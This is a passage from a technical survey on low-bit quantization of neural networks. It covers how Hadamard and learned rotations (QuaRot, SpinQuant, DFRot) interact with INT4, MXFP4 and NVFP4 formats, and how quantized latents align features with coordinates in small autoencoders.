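No published work appears to compare kurtosis between otherwise identical BF16 and FP8 or NVFP4 pretraining runs. Dong and colleagues compare kurtosis between architectures. Liang and colleagues show peak activations for a 350-million-parameter model in both BF16 and FP8, but the ordinary FP8 run collapsed, so it provides little evidence of how a successful model adapts. The simulated INT4 runs in the previous section, where kurtosis fell, remain the better evidence.

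Even a well-matched comparison would be hard to interpret, because engineers add scales, transforms and exemptions that keep large activations from doing much harm, so the network doesn't need to adapt. Without these measures, a run may fail before the network has time to change. Small activations in a successful model could also result from a penalty or a new activation function. A clearer test would vary only how much of the rounding error engineers correct. The comparison with and without Hot-Channel Patch partly does this.

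### Number formats in released models

Many open-weight models are available in 4-bit form, but often only their weights are in 4 bits. Jokar examined the model cards and code repositories of 4-bit releases from 2025 and 2026. The leading mixture-of-experts models among them store weights in 4 bits with a separate scale for each group of weights, keep sensitive tensors in higher precision and use no rotation. Some used quantization-aware training, according to their model cards. A few developers have released versions with learned rotations or with AWQ, a method that rescales channels to protect the most important weights. Releases in the NVFP4 format also quantize activations, with no mention of rotation.

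In a W4A16 model, activations carry no direct rounding cost, although they still multiply the errors in the weights. An error of 0.01 in a weight changes the output by 1 if the activation is 100. If the weights share a step $s_w$ and their errors are independent, the expected squared error of one output is

$$\frac{s_w^2}{12}\sum_m x_m^2.$$

The expected error from rounding weights depends on the length of the activation vector, not on its largest coordinate. For a given weight step, (14, 0, 0, 0) and (7, 7, 7, 7) lead to the same expected error. As with rounded activations, shrinking the whole vector does not help. Training with 4-bit weights and 16-bit activations therefore puts little direct pressure on a network to remove its outlier channels. If groups of weights have different steps, however, a large activation adds less error where the step is smaller.

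## Rotating a trained model before quantizing it

Few released models use rotation, but Jokar describes it as the first step in most research methods that round activations to 4 bits. Rotation can also be used to test how the choice of basis affects accuracy after rounding. An engineer rewrites a trained transformer's weights so that the model computes the same function in different coordinates, then rounds both versions. The features have the same lengths and the same angles between them in both versions, so any difference in accuracy after rounding must come from the axes. Elhage and colleagues inserted fixed rotations before training, but this rotation is applied after training, when the weights can no longer adapt to it, so the test can measure only the loss of accuracy at inference.

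### How QuaRot rotates a transformer

Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues (2024), in *QuaRot*, begin with the learned multipliers in each RMSNorm layer. These act on single channels, so they would give a different result if the channels were mixed first. QuaRot moves them into the matrices that read the normalized vector. If $D$ is the diagonal matrix of multipliers and $Q$ is the rotation, the new weights are

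$$W_{\text{in}} \leftarrow W_{\text{in}}\,D\,Q^\top, \qquad W_{\text{out}} \leftarrow Q\,W_{\text{out}}.$$

Here $Q$ is a Hadamard matrix with random sign flips, and its dimension equals the width of the residual stream. The embedding table and the output head absorb it in the same way. The weights are changed once, before deployment, so rotating the stream adds no computation at inference.

In some models, very small multipliers shrink the outlier channels. Moving these multipliers into the weights means the quantizer receives the outliers at full size, and only the rotation can spread them out.

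The rotation of the stream does not reach the inside of the MLP, where a nonlinear step acts on each neuron separately. Yet the neuron activations $h$ that enter the MLP's last matrix, $W_{\text{down}}$, include some of the worst outliers, which Jokar puts at around a thousand times the median. QuaRot therefore applies a Hadamard transform $H$ to $h$ while the model runs, just after the nonlinear step, and builds the inverse into the matrix:

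$$(Q\,W_{\text{down}}H^\top)(Hh) = Q\,W_{\text{down}}h.$$

Attention needs several further transforms. Rotating every value vector simply rotates the weighted sum that a head outputs:

$$\sum_j a_j\,(Hv_j) = H\sum_j a_jv_j.$$

QuaRot can therefore fold a rotation within each head into the weights on either side. Mixing coordinates from different heads is harder because each head has its own attention weights $a_j$, so QuaRot does this at run time, after every head has computed its sum.

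Queries and keys affect the output only through their dot products, which stay the same when both vectors undergo the same rotation. However, Llama models apply rotary position embeddings between the weight matrices and the dot product. These embeddings rotate pairs of coordinates by angles that depend on the token's position, and a Hadamard transform applied earlier would mix the pairs. So QuaRot transforms the queries and keys after the embeddings, again at run time. This makes it easier to store the keys of earlier tokens in 4 bits.

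Ashkboos and colleagues then rounded the weights with GPTQ and quantized the activations to INT4 with one scale per token, clipping values above 90% of the token's maximum. They also stored keys and values in 4 bits. The table gives Llama 2's perplexity on Wikipedia text and its average accuracy on six tests.

| Parameters | Perplexity, 16-bit | Perplexity, 4-bit | Accuracy, 16-bit | Accuracy, 4-bit |
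|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 5.47 | 6.10 | 69.8% | 65.6% |
| 13 billion | 4.88 | 5.40 | 72.6% | 69.8% |
| 70 billion | 3.32 | 3.79 | 77.1% | 76.0% |

SmoothQuant, which rescales channels without mixing them, gave the two smaller models perplexities of 83 and 36 at 4 bits. With 8 bits throughout, even plain rounding was nearly lossless after rotation, giving the 7-billion-parameter model a perplexity of 5.50. The run-time transform made the MLP's last matrix multiplication take about 1–7% longer.

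Rotation was less successful with Llama 3. Perplexity rose from 6.14 to 8.16 in the 8-billion-parameter model and from 2.86 to 6.66 in the 70-billion-parameter one. The larger model's average accuracy fell from 79.9% to 69.2%.

### Random and learned rotations

Any orthogonal matrix would preserve the model's function, so engineers can choose the one that suits the quantizer. *SpinQuant* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) uses four kinds of rotation and learns two of them.

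| Rotation | What it mixes | Where it goes | How Liu and colleagues choose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| $R_1$ | The residual stream | Into the weights | Learned |
| $R_2$ | Value vectors, within each head | Into the weights | Learned, separately for each layer |
| $R_3$ | Queries and keys, within each head | Applied at run time | Hadamard |
| $R_4$ | Neuron activations entering the MLP's last matrix | Applied at run time | Hadamard |

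SpinQuant tried 100 random settings of its learnable rotations on Llama 2 7B, rounding the model's weights and activations to 4 bits each time. The best rotation gave an average accuracy 13 points above the worst. Random Hadamard matrices did better overall, but their accuracy still varied by 6 points. The 16-bit model was the same in every trial, so all the variation came from the choice of axes.

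Learning starts from a random Hadamard matrix and minimizes the loss of the quantized network with the weights held fixed. An ordinary gradient step would stretch some directions and so spoil the rotation. Liu and colleagues use a method called Cayley SGD, which updates a rotation $R$ with learning rate $\eta$ as

$$R' = \left(I-\tfrac{\eta}{2}Y\right)^{-1}\left(I+\tfrac{\eta}{2}Y\right)R.$$

The matrix $Y$ comes from the gradient and satisfies $Y^\top = -Y$, which guarantees that $R'$ is orthogonal. In two dimensions, $Y$ contains a single number $y$:

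$$Y = \begin{pmatrix}0&-y\\ y&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The update turns $R$ by an angle of $2\arctan(\eta y/2)$, so even a very large step only rotates it further. Liu and colleagues ran 100 steps on 800 text samples, which took about half an hour for an 8-billion-parameter model.

The results below are for Llama 2 7B with plain rounding of weights and activations to 4 bits. The unquantized model has an accuracy of 66.9% and a perplexity of 5.5.

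| Axes | Average accuracy | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 35.6% | about 2,000 |
| Random rotation | 49.4% | 15.9 |
| Random Hadamard matrix | 59.0% | 8.2 |
| Learned rotation | 61.8% | 6.2 |

This is strong evidence that the original axes are a bad choice for 4-bit integers with one scale per token. Rotation also changes the weights' coordinates, but the activations account for most of the difference, since 4-bit weights with 8-bit activations gave a perplexity of only 7.9 on the original axes.

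In the last row, gradient descent could change only the axes, and it found a basis that beat the best of the 100 random ones. A loss that includes 4-bit rounding can therefore favour particular axes over typical random ones. In an ordinary training run, this pressure from rounding would compete with everything else that shapes the weights, including the optimizer's bias toward certain axes.

The error formula predicts that rounding error should be lowest on axes where activations are flatter than Gaussian samples. Some later methods aim for this directly. Jokar describes KurTail, which learns a rotation that brings the kurtosis of the activations close to that of a uniform distribution (1.8, compared with 3 for a Gaussian), and ConQuR, which rotates activations toward the corners of a hypercube, where all coordinates have the same absolute value. On Llama 2 7B, these methods typically improve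 perplexity over random Hadamard matrices by only a fraction of a point.

ResQ, another method in Jokar's survey, concentrates activations instead. It rotates them to their principal directions, keeps the one-eighth of coordinates with the most variance in 8 bits, and rounds the rest to 4. This fits the classical theory, in which concentration helps when coordinates can have different numbers of bits.

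In Liu and colleagues' own tests with all four rotations, learning the rotations raised accuracy by 1.6–2.2 points on two Llama 3 models. They also report a gain of about 16 points for Mistral 7B, but this figure is doubtful. The scores they list for random Hadamard matrices with all four rotations, 52.7% and 52.4%, are identical to those for learned rotations without the run-time transforms, so one pair may be a copying error.

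The run-time transforms make little difference with 8-bit activations but a large difference with 4-bit activations. With GPTQ used for the weights this time, Llama 2 7B at W4A4 reached 57.0% accuracy with only the two folded rotations and 64.1% with all four. For Llama 3 8B, the figures were 51.9% and 65.8%. Rotating the residual stream alone leaves much of the problem unsolved, mainly because the outliers inside the MLP remain concentrated in individual coordinates.

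### Why Hadamard matrices beat other random rotations

Rotating with a random Hadamard matrix gives better 4-bit accuracy than a uniformly random rotation, even though both spread outliers over all coordinates. Xiang and Zhang traced the gap to the few tokens with massive activations. The two rotations reduced rounding error about equally on ordinary tokens. On tokens with massive activations, the random rotation made the error much larger than it was with no rotation, while the Hadamard matrix reduced it slightly.

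Rounding error may explain this. Suppose one coordinate holds nearly all of a token's length. INT4 can store such a peak exactly, both on the original axes and after a Hadamard transform. A random rotation instead gives a crest factor of about 4 when $d$ is 4,096. By the formula for integer formats, the squared error is then about $4^2/(12 \times 7^2)$, or 2.7%, of the vector's squared length. Random rotation usually helps, but not for these tokens, because their original vectors were already easy to round.

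To test whether these tokens caused the gap, Xiang and Zhang kept them in 16 bits and rounded everything else as before. The table gives perplexity with 4-bit weights and activations.

| Model | Random, all tokens 4-bit | Hadamard, all tokens 4-bit | Random, massive tokens 16-bit | Hadamard, massive tokens 16-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 7.71 | 6.20 | 6.10 | 6.10 |
| Llama 2 13B | 5.92 | 5.46 | 5.34 | 5.37 |
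| Llama 3 8B | 10.15 | 8.02 | 7.68 | 7.67 |

The gap vanished in all three models. With 8-bit activations there had been almost none to begin with.

Xiang and Zhang's method, DFRot, refines the rotation by giving these rare tokens extra weight. It alternates between rounding the rotated vectors and finding the rotation that brings the original vectors as close as possible to their rounded versions, a problem with an exact solution. Multiplying the errors on massive tokens by 50 to 200 before squaring them worked best. Ignoring the ordinary tokens made several models worse, and giving all tokens equal weight made one model worse. Compared with QuaRot, DFRot lowered perplexity from 5.92 to 4.97 for Llama 3 70B but raised it from 3.89 to 3.99 for Llama 2 70B.

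Perplexity can also make a rotated model look better than it is. On the knowledge test MMLU, Llama 3 8B scored 62.2% in 16 bits, 51.4% with QuaRot at W4A4 and 51.7% with DFRot.

### What rotation leaves in place

Rotation spreads an outlier across coordinates but doesn't remove it from the activation space. Suppose an outlier channel has a value of 1,000 in a stream with 4,096 coordinates. After a Hadamard transform, it contributes $\pm 1000/\sqrt{4096}$, or about $\pm 15.6$, to every coordinate. Together these contributions still form a component of length 1,000 in one fixed direction, which was along an axis before the transform and is now equally far from every axis.

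Rotation greatly changes statistics that depend on the axes, such as kurtosis, but preserves those that don't. In Llama 2 7B, Liu and colleagues measured a kurtosis above 200 at the matrix inputs of many layers, and about 3 in every layer after a random rotation. The covariance matrix of the activations, $\Sigma$, becomes $Q\Sigma Q^\top$, which has the same eigenvalues, so principal component analysis would find the same dominant directions with the same variances. The average activation vector also keeps its length.

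For the same reason, large activations can still serve their proposed functions after rotation. The large component can still rescale the others through RMSNorm and give attention heads a nearly constant key at the first token. QuaRot's subtitle describes 4-bit inference as "outlier-free", which is true of individual coordinates, but the activations are still unusually large along some directions.

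This makes rotation different from training methods that shrink large activations, even though both lower kurtosis. Rotation keeps the large component in a form that takes fewer bits to store accurately, whereas training with a penalty on the fourth power of activations must replace whatever the large values did.

### Reading single coordinates in a rotated model

Interpretability researchers sometimes study individual channels of the residual stream, such as channel 1423 of Qwen3-235B-A22B, which is unusually large at most tokens. In a rotated copy of the model, position 1423 would look like any other, because it would contain a sum of all the original channels, equally weighted and with random signs.

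Removing single coordinates would also have different effects in a rotated model. Setting coordinate $k$ of the rotated stream to zero removes one arbitrary direction, row $k$ of $Q$, from the original stream. Dettmers and colleagues severely damaged a 6.7-billion-parameter model by removing a handful of outlier channels. In a rotated copy with 4,096 coordinates, removing six of them would remove only about 0.15% of an outlier component's squared length. The two copies compute the same function, so the large effect of removing a channel depends on the axes in which the model stores its weights.

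Methods based on directions work equally well on the rotated model if the directions are rotated too. A linear probe, for example, predicts a property of the text from the dot product of an activation vector $x$ and a learned vector $w$. Since $(Qw)\cdot(Qx) = w\cdot x$, the probe $Qw$ gives the same predictions on the rotated model. Multiplying by $Q$ also converts the feature directions of a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to express activations as combinations of a few directions. A researcher who has both models in 16 bits but does not know $Q$ can recover it from their embedding tables, because each rotated embedding is $Q$ times the original.

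Neurons inside the MLP are still individually meaningful after rotation. The nonlinear step acts on each neuron separately, and QuaRot leaves that step's inputs and outputs unchanged apart from rounding. The run-time Hadamard transform then mixes the neurons, so each 4-bit number that enters the next matrix combines many of them. A researcher who wants to study single neurons in a rotated model should record them before that transform.

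Rotation leaves the attention weights unchanged, apart from rounding, but mixes the coordinates of the value vectors within each head. QuaRot also applies a transform across heads at run time, after which the input to the attention block's output matrix no longer divides into one segment per head.

### Blocks of 16 and 32 numbers

The results above come from integer formats in which a whole token shares one scale. Rotation can help less when only a small group of values shares a scale, as in the blocks of the two FP4 formats that recent hardware supports.

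| | MXFP4 | NVFP4 |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers per block | 32 | 16 |
| Block scale | A power of two | An FP8 number, with a further scale for the whole tensor |
| Average bits per number | 4.25 | 4.5 |

The block scale affects how well each format stores a block's largest value. FP4's top level is 6. If the largest value is 7, the ideal scale is 7/6, or about 1.17. NVFP4 can use 1.125, which stores the value as 6.75. MXFP4's nearest scales are 1 and 2, and the usual rule gives 1, which clips the value to 6.

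*Bridging the Gap Between Promise and Performance for Microscaling FP4 Quantization* (Egiazarian, Panferov et al., 2025) analyzes when rotation helps in these formats. It models the original weights and activations with a heavy-tailed Laplace distribution and the rotated ones with a Gaussian. With an exact scale, the largest value in an unrotated block has no error. When a block is quantized after a Hadamard transform, rotating it back spreads the error evenly across the block, so the largest value receives an average share.

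How much this hurts depends on the group size. In a block of 16 Laplace values, the largest holds about 40% of the squared length on average, compared with about 28% for Gaussian values. A small unrotated block therefore has an advantage, because more of its squared length is free of rounding error. As the group grows, the largest value's share of the squared length shrinks toward zero while the grid it sets gets coarser, so rotation becomes better.

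Egiazarian and colleagues derive such a crossover for the share of squared length $\mathcal{R}$ that does not round to zero in a group of $G$ numbers:

$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{Laplace}} \sim (\log G)^2\,G^{-\delta}, \qquad \mathcal{R}_{\text{Gaussian}} \sim \sqrt{\log G}\;G^{-\delta^2},$$

where $\delta$ is half the smallest nonzero level divided by the largest, or 1/24 for FP4. Because $\delta^2$ is smaller than $\delta$, the Gaussian share falls more slowly and eventually becomes the larger one. But these formulas hold for very large groups. In blocks of 16 or 32, the numbers that round to zero hold only about 0.1% of the squared length under either distribution, so this effect can't decide which is better. The stronger evidence for a crossover at practical sizes is numerical. In samples from a Laplace distribution and in tensors from Llama 3.1 8B, rotation increased the average NVFP4 error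 in small groups and reduced it in large ones.

MXFP4 loses less from rotation. Its power-of-two scale usually doesn't map the largest value in a block exactly onto an FP4 value, so that value has an ordinary rounding error even without rotation.

Egiazarian and colleagues tested these predictions on the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B. They rounded weights and activations to the nearest level, with and without a Hadamard transform confined to small blocks. The scores are averages over four tests, and the 16-bit model scored 78.93.

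| Format | No rotation | Block-wise Hadamard |
|---|---|---|
| INT4, blocks of 32 | 73.11 | 74.75 |
| MXFP4 | 69.32 | 70.45 |
| NVFP4 | 74.73 | 74.05 |
| NVFP4's blocks and scales with INT4 levels | 75.13 | 75.74 |

The last two rows differ only in the spacing of their levels, yet rotation hurts with FP4 levels and helps with INT4 levels, so block size alone does not explain the NVFP4 result. However, the differences are small, NVFP4 scores varied by about 0.3 points between random seeds, and the results come from one model.

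Better rounding methods reduce the loss further. Egiazarian and colleagues combined block-wise rotation with GPTQ and optimized scales. In NVFP4, this combination scored 75.84 and GPTQ without rotation scored 75.72, so the choice of basis made little difference in that format. In MXFP4, the combination scored 73.65 and GPTQ alone scored 70.62, although the optimized scales may account for part of that gain.

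### Changing only the group size

A more direct test holds the levels fixed and changes how many numbers share a scale. Lee, Park and colleagues (2024) did this in *AMXFP4*, using a random Hadamard transform on three Llama models. They gave every format FP8 scales, so their MXFP4 lacks the power-of-two scales of the standard format. They also quantized the attention weights, which QuaRot leaves in 16 bits. The table gives perplexity with 4-bit weights and activations.

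| Model and levels | Whole row, no rotation | Whole row, rotated | Groups of 32, no rotation | Groups of 32, rotated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, FP4 | 475.62 | 11.88 | 6.49 | 10.09 |
| Llama 2 13B, FP4 | 99.33 | 10.81 | 5.69 | 6.89 |
| Llama 3 8B, FP4 | 85.07 | 13.27 | 8.35 | 9.48 |
| Llama 2 13B, INT4 | 2,988.82 | 35.32 | 6.11 | 6.18 |
| Llama 3 8B, INT4 | 2,603.42 | 100.95 | 9.01 | 9.96 |

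Rotation prevented a collapse when each row had a single scale, but it made every model worse when each group of 32 values had its own scale. The unrotated models with groups of 32 were also better than any of the models with row-wide scales. Lee and colleagues found that kurtosis within groups of 32 was about as low without rotation as with it, so few outliers remained for rotation to remove.

They blame the harm on asymmetry. In small groups, the average value is often well above or below zero, which wastes levels on one side of the grid. Rotation scattered these averages more widely. A large constant offset on one channel might be responsible, because rotation spreads it over every group in the model. Their format, AMXFP4, which uses separate scales for positive and negative numbers, lowered the unrotated perplexities to 6.22, 5.47 and 7.72.

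In a separate comparison on Llama 2 7B with FP4 levels and groups of 32, perplexity was 5.93 without rotation, 9.23 with a random rotation and 6.10 with SpinQuant, which learns the rotation. Learning the rotation avoided most of the increase in perplexity but did not improve on using no rotation.

Lee and colleagues' results for INT4 conflict with those of Egiazarian and colleagues, who found that rotation helped in groups of 32. One important difference is that Egiazarian and colleagues mixed coordinates only within small blocks, while Lee and colleagues followed QuaRot and mixed them across the whole vector.

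### Global and block-wise rotation

Egiazarian and colleagues found the same difference within a single study. In their MXFP4 test, the model scored 69.32 without rotation, 70.45 with block-wise rotation, and 62.90 with QuaRot's global rotation.

Part of the explanation may be that blocks already confine the damage from an outlier, and a global rotation lets it out. Suppose a vector has 4,095 ordinary coordinates drawn from a Gaussian with variance 1, and one outlier of 256. A global Hadamard transform adds 4 or −4 to every coordinate. The formula for integer rounding gives approximately these total squared errors in INT4:

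| Numbers sharing a scale | Original axes | After a global Hadamard transform |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 4,095 | 400 |
| 32 | 70 | 260 |

With one scale for the whole vector, the outlier causes every other number to round to zero, and rotation reduces the error tenfold. With blocks of 32, the outlier reduces the precision of only the 31 other numbers in its block, and the other 127 blocks keep a fine grid. Rotating the whole vector then makes the grid coarser in all 128 blocks, so the error nearly quadruples.

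Lin, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *DuQuant++*, also argue for matching the size of the rotation to MXFP4's blocks. Their method builds a 32-by-32 rotation around the channels with the largest outliers and uses it in every block. Llama 3 8B had a perplexity of 6.14 in 16 bits, 6.88 with this method and 9.46 with QuaRot. The comparison with QuaRot favours DuQuant++, because it also used GPTQ and rescaled channels, while this version of QuaRot rounded weights to the nearest level. Perplexity with DuQuant++ was 0.41 lower than with Egiazarian and colleagues' block-wise method, which also uses GPTQ.

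The confinement argument cannot fully explain the gap between global and block-wise rotation on MXFP4. NVFP4 has even smaller blocks, so by that argument a global rotation should do more harm there, but QuaRot scored 74.10 in that format and block-wise rotation scored 74.05. SpinQuant also rotates the stream globally, yet it scored 69.40 in MXFP4, slightly above no rotation. Jokar lists the MXFP4 gap as a result that his theory does not explain.

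### Tokens of different sizes

Rotation also cannot change how long one token's vector is compared with another's. This matters when all tokens share a scale. He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rotation Is Token-Blind*, prove that rotation then improves every token's signal-to-noise ratio by the same factor, under the usual model of rounding error. If $h_i$ is the vector of token $i$ and $\Delta$ is the shared step, the ratio is

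$$\text{SNR}_i = \frac{\lVert h_i\rVert^2}{d\,\Delta^2/12}.$$

A rotation can reduce the quantization step size $\Delta$, but all tokens share the same $\Delta$, and rotation does not change the lengths of their vectors. If one token's vector is one sixth as long as another's, its signal-to-noise ratio is 1/36 of the other's both before and after rotation.

The paper's main example is MapAnything, a transformer that reconstructs three-dimensional scenes from photographs. One special token determines the scale of the whole scene, so an error in it affects every distance in the output. Its vector is about one-sixth as long as the longest token vector. With 4-bit weights and activations, rotation raised a score for estimated camera positions from 77.0 to 83.7 on one data set, compared with 98.9 in full precision. Adding the same correction to every token raised the score to 88.2, and a further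 correction for the scale token alone raised it to 91.4. In two other 3D models, where no short token had so much influence on the output, the token-specific correction changed the score by less than 0.05 points.

This problem affects language models less because RMSNorm scales every token's vector to the same length, apart from the effect of its learned multipliers, before the matrices that read from the residual stream. The input to the MLP's last matrix isn't normalized this way, so its length can differ widely between tokens. Using a separate scale for each token, as QuaRot does, solves the problem there too.

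## Small models in which quantization aligns features with coordinates

The rotation experiments suggest that a shared integer scale usually favours spreading strong features over many coordinates. But in some small image models, quantization during training led individual coordinates to align with single features.

### Latent quantization

An autoencoder's encoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers called latents, and its decoder reconstructs the image from them. Training a plain autoencoder does little to give each latent its own meaning, because the decoder can learn to undo any rotation of the latents. Disentanglement research aims to make separate latents represent separate factors, such as an object's shape and colour, without giving the network labels for those factors.

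Hsu, Dorrell and colleagues (2023), in *Disentanglement via Latent Quantization*, aligned features with coordinates by restricting the values that latents can take. Their quantized-latent autoencoder (QLAE) has a list of ten allowed values for each latent. The quantizer replaces the encoder's output for each latent with the nearest value on that latent's list, and the decoder receives only the result. The allowed values start evenly spaced between −0.5 and 0.5 and move during training, but at any moment they are the same for every image. The straight-through estimator passes gradients through the rounding. Two small loss terms pull the allowed values and the encoder's outputs toward each other, and unusually strong weight decay favours simple networks.

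Hsu and colleagues used four data sets in which every image has known factors. Shapes3D has 480,000 images of simple objects and six factors. MPI3D shows a real robot arm and has seven factors. Falcor3D shows a single scene under different lighting and camera positions, also with seven factors. Isaac3D shows a simulated robot arm and has nine. Each network had twice as many latents as its data set had factors.

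To measure disentanglement, let $N_{ij}$ be the fraction of the uncertainty about factor $i$ that knowing latent $j$ removes. With $n$ factors, the main score is

$$\text{InfoM} = \frac{\bar{p} - 1/n}{1 - 1/n}, \qquad \bar{p} = \text{average over latents } j \text{ of } \frac{\max_i N_{ij}}{\sum_i N_{ij}}.$$

InfoM is 1 when each latent carries information about only one factor, and 0 when each latent is equally informative about all factors. If there are six factors and every latent has $N = 0.8$ for one and 0.2 for another, the score is 0.76. A rotation that mixed perfectly separated latents would lower the score without losing information, so InfoM measures alignment with the axes more directly than kurtosis does.

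### Separating quantization from weight decay

The table gives InfoM for several autoencoders. BioAE uses the nonnegative activities and energy penalty that Whittington and colleagues studied, and β-VAE limits how much information the latents carry.

| Model | Shapes3D | MPI3D | Falcor3D | Isaac3D | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain autoencoder | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| BioAE | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
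| β-VAE | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| QLAE without weight decay | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| QLAE with one list for all latents | 0.96 | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| QLAE | 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.76 |

Quantization without weight decay raised the mean from 0.40 to 0.63, and weight decay added another 0.13. Weight decay did not produce the same effect in the plain autoencoder, but Hsu and colleagues chose the best of only four settings for that model, all between 0 and 0.1. They tried values up to 1 for QLAE, so the plain model might have improved somewhat with stronger weight decay.

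All these autoencoders used AdamW, so the optimizer's preference for coordinate axes can't by itself explain the differences. The autoencoders also differed on a second score, D, which uses the same technique for continuous and quantized latents. Estimating $N_{ij}$ requires different techniques for the two, which is another possible explanation for the differences in the first score. D measures how far decision trees rely on separate latents to predict separate factors. Its mean was 0.12 for the plain autoencoder, 0.49 for QLAE without weight decay and 0.59 for the full method.

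Quantization also helped in a generative adversarial network, which learns to produce images that a second network cannot distinguish from real ones. Adding quantization raised mean InfoM from 0.50 to 0.63.

### Why fixed levels can favour the axes

Hsu and colleagues write that they do not understand why their method works so well. Their intuition is that a network with few allowed values has to build its codes by combining them, which lets the decoder give each value a consistent meaning.

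A small example shows how quantization can favour features aligned with the axes. Suppose two independent factors each take the values −1 and 1, and each latent is quantized to two levels. If each factor has its own latent, levels at −1 and 1 store every combination exactly. After a 45-degree rotation, each latent takes three values, $-\sqrt{2}$, 0 and $\sqrt{2}$, so two of them must share a level. Even with the best choice of levels, the squared error is a third of the signal's energy, and two of the four combinations become indistinguishable.

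INT4 with a scale for each vector has no such preference, since it stores both flat vectors and single peaks exactly.

The same shortage of levels appears in Shapes3D. Object scale has eight values and object shape has four, so ten levels are enough for a latent to store either one. But a latent that stored both would need 32 levels to distinguish every combination.

But with twelve latents and ten levels each, the network as a whole has $10^{12}$ possible codes for 480,000 images, so it could give every image an arbitrary code that mixed all the factors. The decoder would then have to learn a very complicated function, which strong weight decay discourages. This probably explains why quantization and weight decay work better together.

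Fixed levels also remove the usual drawback of putting a strong feature on a single coordinate, because a large value on one latent does not change the levels of the others.

Separate lists are not essential, though. With one list for all latents, InfoM on Shapes3D was 0.96, about the same as with separate lists, although it fell on the other three data sets. QLAE's levels, unlike INT4's, do not depend on the largest value in the current vector, which is probably the more important difference.

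The type of data also matters. The earlier comparison of quantizers found no advantage for either basis with Gaussian data and separate scales. The factors here instead take a few discrete values, and mixing them creates many intermediate values. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that their method may suit these benchmarks especially well, since the factors are discrete and the images almost free of noise. MPI3D has two factors with 40 values each, and QLAE can represent such factors with several latents.

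### Scalar and vector codebooks

If a shortage of levels causes the alignment, more levels should weaken it. Baykal, Kandemir and Unal (2024), in *Disentanglement with Factor Quantized Variational Autoencoders*, varied the number of levels on Shapes3D. Their basic model, QVAE, uses one list of values (a codebook) for all latents. Each latent's quantized value is drawn at random from this list, with values closer to the unquantized one more likely. A second model, FactorQVAE, adds a penalty on statistical dependence between latents.

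They also replaced the single numbers in the codebook with vectors of 8 or 16 numbers. Each latent then becomes a vector, which the quantizer rounds as a whole.

| Codebook | QVAE, InfoM | QVAE, D | FactorQVAE, InfoM | FactorQVAE, D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 numbers | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| 64 numbers | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| 128 numbers | 0.51 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| 64 vectors of length 8 | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.78 |
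| 64 vectors of length 16 | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.75 |

Baykal and colleagues conclude that the number of levels makes little difference. The D scores fit this conclusion, but InfoM fell sharply in both models when the number of levels rose from 64 to 128. Three of the factors in Shapes3D have ten values each, so any two of them have 100 combinations, which fit into 128 levels but not into 64. InfoM therefore dropped as the shortage argument predicts. This is only weak evidence, because the test used one data set and had no error bars, and D showed no such drop.

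The vector codebooks lowered both scores. Baykal and colleagues suggest that vectors carry more information, which lets the network concentrate on reconstruction. But by one common measure, the capacity is the same. *A Unified Rate-Distortion Perspective on Vector, Product, and Scalar Quantization* (Fang, Mou and colleagues, 2026) defines a quantizer's rate as the number of tokens times the base-2 logarithm of the number of codes. If each latent counts as a token, twelve latents with 64 codes each have a rate of 72 bits, whether the codes are numbers or vectors.

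Another explanation is geometric. Sixty-four numbers lie on a line, so a latent that holds two factors has to interleave their combinations, and the decoder must learn a jagged function to separate them. Vectors can instead form an 8-by-8 grid, with one factor along each side, so a simple decoder can read both factors from the same latent.

Scalar quantization aligns features with coordinates more strongly than vector quantization because it is less flexible, not because it compresses better. Fang and colleagues show that at equal rate, the best scalar quantizer can never have a lower squared error than the best vector quantizer, because any grid of scalar levels is also a possible vector codebook. A vector codebook can also rotate with the data, so its best error is the same in every rotated basis. A scalar quantizer lacks this freedom, so its best error can depend on the basis.

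Baykal and colleagues also reran QLAE on three of the original data sets and found smaller effects.

| Data set | QLAE, original InfoM | QLAE, rerun InfoM | Plain autoencoder, rerun InfoM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D | 0.95 | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| Isaac3D | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.39 |
| MPI3D | 0.61 | 0.31 | 0.30 |

The settings they list for QLAE include no weight decay, which may account for much of the gap. On Shapes3D, their score is close to the 0.69 that Hsu and colleagues obtained without weight decay. The two studies also used different networks and numbers of levels. On MPI3D, the only data set with real photographs, quantization barely changed InfoM but raised D from 0.10 to 0.36, so the size of the effect depends on the measure. FactorQVAE did better than QLAE on Shapes3D and Isaac3D, with InfoM scores of 0.84 and 0.68, but reached only 0.33 on MPI3D.

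### A penalty on total activity

A penalty on the sum of absolute activations can also align features with coordinates. In *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2024) studied why a neuron can respond to several unrelated features even when the network has enough neurons to give each feature its own.

Their toy model is an autoencoder that receives one feature at a time. Its hidden layer has no nonlinearity and allows negative values, so without the penalty, rotating that layer would make no difference. In this respect, the hidden layer is more like the residual stream than the nonnegative codes of Whittington and colleagues are.

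Let $a$ be the vector of hidden activations for one feature, and $\lambda$ the strength of the penalty. Reconstruction is perfect when $a$ has length 1. Ignoring constant factors and interference from other features, each nonzero activation changes during training as

$$\frac{d|a_k|}{dt} = (1-\lVert a\rVert^2)\,|a_k| - \lambda.$$

The first term, from reconstruction, is proportional to the activation, while the penalty subtracts the same amount from every activation. Activations above the threshold $\lambda/(1-\lVert a\rVert^2)$ therefore grow, and those below it shrink. If $\lambda$ is 0.01 and the squared length is 0.90, the threshold is 0.1, so an activation of 0.15 grows. When the squared length reaches 0.95, the threshold is 0.2 and the same activation shrinks. The threshold keeps rising until only one activation remains, and the feature then lies on a single axis.

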